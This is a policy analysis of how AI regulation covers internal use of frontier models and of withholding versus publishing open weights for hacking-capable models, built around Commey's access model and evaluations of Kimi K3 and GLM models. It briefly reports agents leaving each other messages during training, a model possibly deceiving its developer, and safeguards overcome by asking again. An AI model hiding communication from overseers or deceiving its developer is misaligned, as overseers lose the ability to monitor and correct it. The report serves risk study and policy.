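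Public release would also spread power less evenly than its supporters suggest. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to attack the Navier–Stokes problem, and a citizen with the same model and an ordinary budget could run only a few. Release would also help would-be plotters who have no model of their own. The argument about power therefore supports giving several independent institutions enough access to check what a company can do, but it does not by itself support open weights. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing the strongest capabilities among several parties. A legislature, a court's technical experts and a rival company could each have vetted access.

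Nobody has attempted a coup of this kind, and the argument concerns systems more capable than today's. The July intrusion shows that a company can have a model with unusual offensive abilities for weeks before anyone outside knows it exists. No person gained power from the attack, so it is not evidence for the argument about coups.

### Which rules reach internal use

Most AI regulation takes effect when a company releases a system. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that governments therefore have the least information about a system when its developers least understand its risks. Unless something escapes, internal use doesn't generate the complaints, press reports and independent research that public use does.

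California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly closes this gap. Large developers must publish a plan that covers catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, and regularly send summaries of their assessments of those risks to the state's emergency office. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. The Hugging Face intrusion was far below that threshold. Because it also injured nobody, the law would probably require a report only if a model had deceived its developer in a way that substantially raised catastrophic risk. The law was already in force when the intrusion happened in July, but its planning and reporting requirements did not prevent it.

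New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California usually gives them 15 days.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. For the most capable models, the code calls for signatories to assess serious risks throughout a model's life, including before release. But the Act's duties mainly concern models that a company places on the European market. The Act's preamble excludes a company's own model if the company uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A research prototype could fall within that exclusion, though this is less clear if the prototype's work goes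 into a commercial model.

Companies' own rules can go further than the law. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) explains that OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the highest level of cyber risk, whether or not the company plans to release it. The framework also calls for OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI first placed a model, GPT-6 Astra, at this level on 1 September, so these requirements apparently did not apply to the research model in July. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes another rule, an alignment test that can block a model before staff begin to use it, though OpenAI decides what counts as passing.

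In September, Anthropic promised to embed outside evaluators within the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. These evaluators could provide a more independent check, and they would already be in place before any damage occurred, whereas Wijk and colleagues arrived afterwards. How much they could prevent depends on whether they may examine unreleased models, talk to any member of staff and publish without the company's approval. No law requires either company to grant those terms. An evaluator allowed to look at training in May could have asked why agents were leaving each other messages. OpenAI limited the August investigation to a period starting on 26 June, and an evaluator restricted to those dates would have missed the first six weeks of messages.

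## Open-weight releases: how much time withholding buys

A developer that withholds a model controls access only to that model. Once another developer publishes the weights of a comparable one, people with suitable computers can have much the same capability. The length of the delay depends on how soon such a substitute appears and who can use it, and its usefulness depends on how much defenders get done in the meantime.

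### DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had introduced the first prominent reasoning model, o1-preview, four months earlier, but only as a hosted service. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis of scores on a test called WeirdML, describes R1 as the first really capable open reasoning model. By comparison, open models had taken more than a year to match GPT-4.

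DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, including commercial use. It also released six smaller models that need much less computing power. Commey notes that these releases put capable reasoning models beyond the control of any single American laboratory. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, which is probably an exaggeration. However, they think two open models from the summer of 2026, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, can do much of the programming that Anthropic's customers pay for.

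Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, announced Kimi K3 and offered it through its own service on 16 July 2026. It published the weights on 27 July. According to Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than 1,800 times as many as the full version of GPT-2.

Anyone may download K3, but few people can run it. Its weights take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), which would take about 35 hours to download at 100 megabits a second. The weights alone would fill the memory of 20 specialised chips with 80 gigabytes each, and Moonshot recommends using at least 64 chips. By comparison, the larger of two open models OpenAI released in 2025 runs on one 80-gigabyte chip, and the smaller needs only 16 gigabytes of memory.

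Government agencies and large companies can buy or rent enough chips to run K3, but small hospitals usually cannot, and neither can most petty criminals. Both groups could pay a hosting company to run the model, but the hospitals would then lose much of the privacy that makes open weights attractive, and the criminals would expose their activity to the host. Licences can be another obstacle for honest users. Lv describes K3's licence as a modified MIT licence, while SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* lists it as "other", so a company would need to read the terms before building a product on the model.

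The amount of hardware needed for a given ability tends to fall over time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research on the subject, includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models within a year. If that continues, an ability that needs 64 chips today may soon need only one or two.

### How far open models lag behind

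Researchers usually measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by counting the months between a new open model's release and the release of the first closed model that scored at least as well. Using an index that combines many tests, Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models had been four months behind on average since January. Its October 2025 estimate was three months.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking ability separately in July 2026. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a simulated company network that AISI also used to test Mythos Preview, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the simulation results weaker evidence because they come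 from only a few networks.

| Source | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, most of 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

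The latest figure suggests that the cyber lag had not shrunk to a few weeks, despite the many open models released over the summer. It does not show that the lag has grown since July, because Epoch AI and AISI use different tests.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. If AISI's range of four to seven months holds, comparable open models would appear roughly between August and November. AISI warned against relying on such a forecast, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were unusually large advances that open developers might take longer to match.

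Part of the forecast came true early with Kimi K3. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint evaluation by AISI and its American counterpart, reports that K3 completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. So 111 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the public could download a model with some chance of completing the same attack.

K3 was much weaker at writing exploits. In 41 tasks based on flaws in the Chrome browser, it never gained the ability to run code of its choice on the target, while the strongest American models did so in 20 tasks on average. On the simulated network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest models. K3 could therefore partly replace those models in an attack on a small, poorly defended network, but it was a poor replacement for taking over an up-to-date browser.

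Z.ai's GLM-5.3 followed in August. Z.ai's description, *GLM-5.3*, says that the model's cyber ability "developed faster than we expected" and that it more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on exploitation tests. Z.ai kept GLM-5.2's base model and improved only the later stages of training, so a developer with an adequate base model can make large gains without training a new one. Epoch AI's October estimate refers to GLM-5.3. If the estimate is measured from the model's release, GLM-5.3 matched the closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview.

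### What the lag does not measure

The lag is the age of the closed model that an open one has matched, not the time people will wait for an open equivalent of today's best model. For example, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another general index, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60, and GLM-5.2's result couldn't show when an open model would reach that score.

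*How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers have not seen, and suggests that public tests underestimate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. A measured lag of four months might then be closer to eight. The paper also notes that tests could overestimate the gap, because researchers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose versions may perform worse than the originals. AISI thinks its own tests slightly underestimated open models because it did little to get the best performance from them.

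Open models may also do worse on unfamiliar work than their scores suggest. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, thinks they sometimes generalise less well than closed models. Clark sees AISI's results as a sign of this, because GLM-5.2 was further behind in the long attack than on short tasks. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells closed models. AISI could not say whether GLM-5.2 stopped because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not keep a long plan going.

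Some open models may catch up partly through distillation, by training on closed models' answers. If so, the lag behind a publicly hosted model is an unreliable guide to the lag behind a withheld one, because outsiders cannot collect the withheld model's answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness at exploits. Safeguards on closed models may have kept answers about exploits out of K3's training data, though the test scores cannot confirm this explanation. OpenAI reported more attempts to distil its models in November, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

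Governments can influence the lag but have little control over publication abroad. As Commey points out, American limits on chip exports may slow the training of future Chinese models, but they cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing weights it has already trained. China regulates AI services offered to its own public, but these rules do not let it recall copies of the weights in other countries.

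### Who finds a substitute first

A lag of several months affects some groups differently from others. Commey's model includes three groups: capable adversaries such as state agencies and organised criminals, opportunistic misusers with few resources, and the many separate organisations and volunteers who defend software. A developer with a finished model can choose among four policies: controlled access, a defender-first window followed by public release, immediate release of safeguarded open weights, or immediate release of minimally restricted open weights.

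Under restriction, capable adversaries find a substitute at a rate λ<sub>S</sub> per year and defenders at a rate λ<sub>D</sub>. Commey measures how long each group can expect to have the capability, giving less weight to years further in the future. For a group with rate λ, this discounted time is

A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

where ρ is the discount rate. For any fixed ρ, A rises as λ rises. The group that finds substitutes faster therefore always has more discounted time with the capability. This gives Commey's central result, that restriction gives capable adversaries an access advantage exactly when λ<sub>S</sub> is greater than λ<sub>D</sub>.

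Commey's baseline sets λ<sub>S</sub> at 0.95, λ<sub>D</sub> at 0.70 and ρ at 0.35. With these values, restriction delays defenders longer than adversaries, by about 1.43 years on average compared with 1.05. The formula gives defenders 1.90 discounted years of access and adversaries 2.09, while immediate release would give both groups 2.86. In a particular case, defenders might still get a substitute first.

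The result does not show that release is better, because release adds a different amount of capability to each group. Assuming the model is equally useful to everyone, we can compare the groups after one year at the baseline rates.

| Group | Chance of having a substitute after a year of restriction | Share of the capability that release would add |
|---|---|---|
| Capable adversaries | 61% | 39% |
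| Defenders | 50% | 50% |
| Opportunistic misusers | Close to zero | Nearly all |

Release helps defenders more than capable adversaries here, but it helps opportunistic misusers most. In another of Commey's examples, defenders find substitutes at a rate of 1.5 a year and adversaries at only 0.2. But there, release adds about 3.7 times as much capability to adversaries as to defenders, because most defenders would have found a substitute anyway.

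According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), some security researchers complain that the limits on OpenAI's access tier for defenders already put them behind attackers who use open models with the safeguards removed. Commey's result could arise this way in practice, but the complaint does not establish how quickly either group finds substitutes. Defenders can use open models too, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2 in July.

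### When a defender-first window works

A window protects an organisation only if it puts its defences in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the window closes. Commey gives the probability of this as

P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e<sup>−(μ+λ)τ</sup>)

μ is the yearly rate at which selected defenders finish deploying protection, λ is the yearly rate at which capable adversaries find a substitute (the λ<sub>S</sub> above), and τ is the length of the window in years. The first part of the formula is the chance that defenders finish first with unlimited time. The second is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

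The 63 days between Mythos Preview and Fable 5 are an example. With Commey's baseline values, μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95, the first part is about 0.725. Sixty-three days is 0.173 years, so the second part is about 0.449, and P is about 0.33. The probability that adversaries find a substitute first is about 0.12. The most likely outcome, at 0.55, is that neither side has finished by day 63.

| Case | μ | λ | Window | P |
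|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline rates, very short window | 2.5 | 0.95 | 14 days | 0.09 |
| Baseline rates | 2.5 | 0.95 | 63 days | 0.33 |
| Window twice as long | 2.5 | 0.95 | 126 days | 0.50 |
| Defenders twice as fast | 5 | 0.95 | 63 days | 0.54 |
| Adversaries about twice as fast | 2.5 | 2 | 63 days | 0.30 |
| Commey's slow-defender case | 0.5 | 4 | One year | 0.11 |

In a window as short as 63 days, defenders' speed matters much more than adversaries'. Doubling defenders' speed raises P from 0.33 to 0.54, while roughly doubling adversaries' speed lowers it only to 0.30, because few adversaries would find a substitute in that time at either speed. In the slow-defender case, defenders need two years on average and adversaries three months, so withholding would succeed only one time in nine even with an unlimited window.

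Commey assumed all these rates to illustrate the argument rather than estimating them from data, so 0.33 does not measure how well Project Glasswing worked. The baseline μ may be too high for open-source software. It implies that 27% of deployments would finish within 45 days, whereas maintainers had patched 14% of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported by that point, although some of the reports must have been recent.

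The formula also describes one typical organisation and assumes that the window closes at public release. But a release with safeguards need not close it. Attackers who wanted Fable 5's full hacking ability still had to defeat its safeguards. If those had held for another 63 days, the window would have been 126 days, and P would have been about 0.50. Publishing the weights is more likely to close the window on the day of release, because users can remove the safeguards from their own copies.

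On 14 August, Z.ai said it would delay releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's cyber ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that the company spent this defender-first window on a safety evaluation with vetted security partners. At the baseline rates, two weeks gives a typical defender only a 9% chance of finishing first. It may be long enough to test the model and warn the makers of important software, but not to repair much of that software.

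Commey therefore recommends tying the end of a window to results, such as tested patches and help for organisations that could not otherwise install them. A developer could then release the model early if defenders worked quickly, but would have a reason to wait if they were slow, unless a substitute had already appeared. Outside help can also increase μ. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that checks AI-assisted vulnerability reports and passes them to the people who can fix them. The announcement did not include a measure of how much faster repairs had become.

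### Which policy wins in the model

Commey combined the benefits and harms of each policy into a welfare score and compared the policies under 2,048 sets of assumptions. Thirteen assumptions varied, including the rates above, the amount of opportunistic misuse and the benefits of wider access. Each figure below is the percentage of these sets in which a policy had the highest score.

| Policy | Main ranges | Wider ranges |
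|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 6.8% | 10.6% |

These percentages are shares of the 2,048 points, which Commey spread across ranges chosen to illustrate the argument. They are not probabilities, so a share of 43.6% doesn't show how likely an option is to be best in a particular case. The shares also depend on how wide the ranges are. Controlled access wins in 7.7% of cases with narrow ranges and in 32.3% with wide ones, where it wins almost as often as safeguarded open weights.

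The model is more useful for showing which assumptions matter. Controlled access is the best option in 2.5% of cases when opportunistic misuse is in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it is in the highest. That share falls from 31.5% to 6.5% as the benefits of wider access rise from the lowest quarter to the highest. It falls less, from 25.3% to 12.9%, as adversaries find substitutes faster. A developer that could measure only one of these would learn more from the amount of misuse than from the speed of its most capable adversaries.

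Many of the comparisons between release policies are also close. At the baseline, a defender-first window only narrowly beats releasing safeguarded open weights. The best window length is 1.72 years, close to the two-year maximum Commey allowed, and Commey says it should not be read as a recommendation. In a separate test with the baseline values, immediate release of safeguarded weights beat a window only when defenders could start using the published model sooner than capable adversaries could. Kimi K3's hardware needs make that condition harder to meet, since a state agency is more likely than a small charity to have 64 suitable chips.

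The strong result for safeguarded open weights depends on the safeguards deterring casual misusers. Commey assumes that they deter 62% of opportunistic misuse at the baseline and at least 30% across the main ranges. The joint evaluation found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or attack the simulated network. DeepSeek's V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's short tasks, but AISI overcame the refusals by asking again a few times. For hacking, these releases therefore look closer to minimally restricted weights, which did worst in Commey's model, than to safeguarded ones.

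### What nobody has measured

Commey lists six quantities that the model needs and that nobody has measured. The closest evidence for each is weak.

| Unmeasured quantity | Closest evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Time that capable adversaries need to get an adequate substitute by any route | Lags between releases, which leave out theft and private development |
| Time and cost for different defenders to get a substitute they can legally use | Hardware recommendations and licence terms |
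| Time from getting a model to having working protection in place | Early patch counts from Project Glasswing |
| Number of attackers whom only public release would enable, and the harm they would do | Tests of what models can do, which do not count attackers |
| Extra protection that wider participation produces, and the relative cost of attack and defence | Prices of test runs, which leave out staff, access to targets and repairs |
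| How often hosted safeguards block legitimate defence, how long an exception takes, and whether sensitive data can stay in-house | Hugging Face's experience in one incident |

Developers and governments could collect much of this information. A developer running a defender-first programme could record when each organisation received the model and when its users were protected. Hosting companies could count the legitimate requests they block and measure how long exceptions take to approve. New attackers are harder to count because they try to hide their identities and tools. Yet assumptions about the amount of opportunistic misuse are among those that most affect the ranking of policies.

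### The case against publishing the weights

The strongest argument against publishing a dangerous model's weights is that the developer can never recall them and that low-skilled misusers gain the most, because they were the least likely to find a substitute. AISI describes the result as "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Moonshot, for example, cannot switch off the copies of K3 that people downloaded in July.

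Open models are also cheap to use. Using advertised prices, AISI estimated that one long simulated attack costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as the others, but at that price an attacker can afford many failed attempts.

In October, Epoch AI showed how an attacker could use an open model against people whose software is only slightly out of date. Mozilla can publish the code for a Firefox security fix before users receive the update that contains it, and attackers can study the fix in that interval. Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A victim would only have to click once. Specialists ran the experiment, so it does not show that a beginner could do the same, but an ordinary criminal could afford the price.

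Supporters of open models reply that defenders gain too. Delangue of Hugging Face argues that a system that stops one attack can then fend off millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Papadatos, a critic also quoted in the article, thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both claims could be true of different defenders. A company that updates its customers' software automatically can spread one fix widely, while a hospital with old equipment may have to test every change first.

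The argument against publication applies most strongly to the company that holds the weights, and gives other companies less reason to withhold their models. Anthropic could keep Mythos Preview from the public, but it could not stop Moonshot or Z.ai from publishing their own models. American oversight has a similar gap, since The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risk of closed models did not cover open ones as of August.

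Evidence of actual harm is only beginning to appear. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsidered the subject at the end of October, after a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that some people called "Black October". Lambert thinks the cyber risks of AI had started to materialise, but also sees the strain on emergency security teams as a sign that the system was working. Disclosures rise when either defenders or attackers search old code with better tools. To find out whether open weights made matters worse, investigators would have to establish which models the attackers used and whether they could have got the same help from a hosted model.
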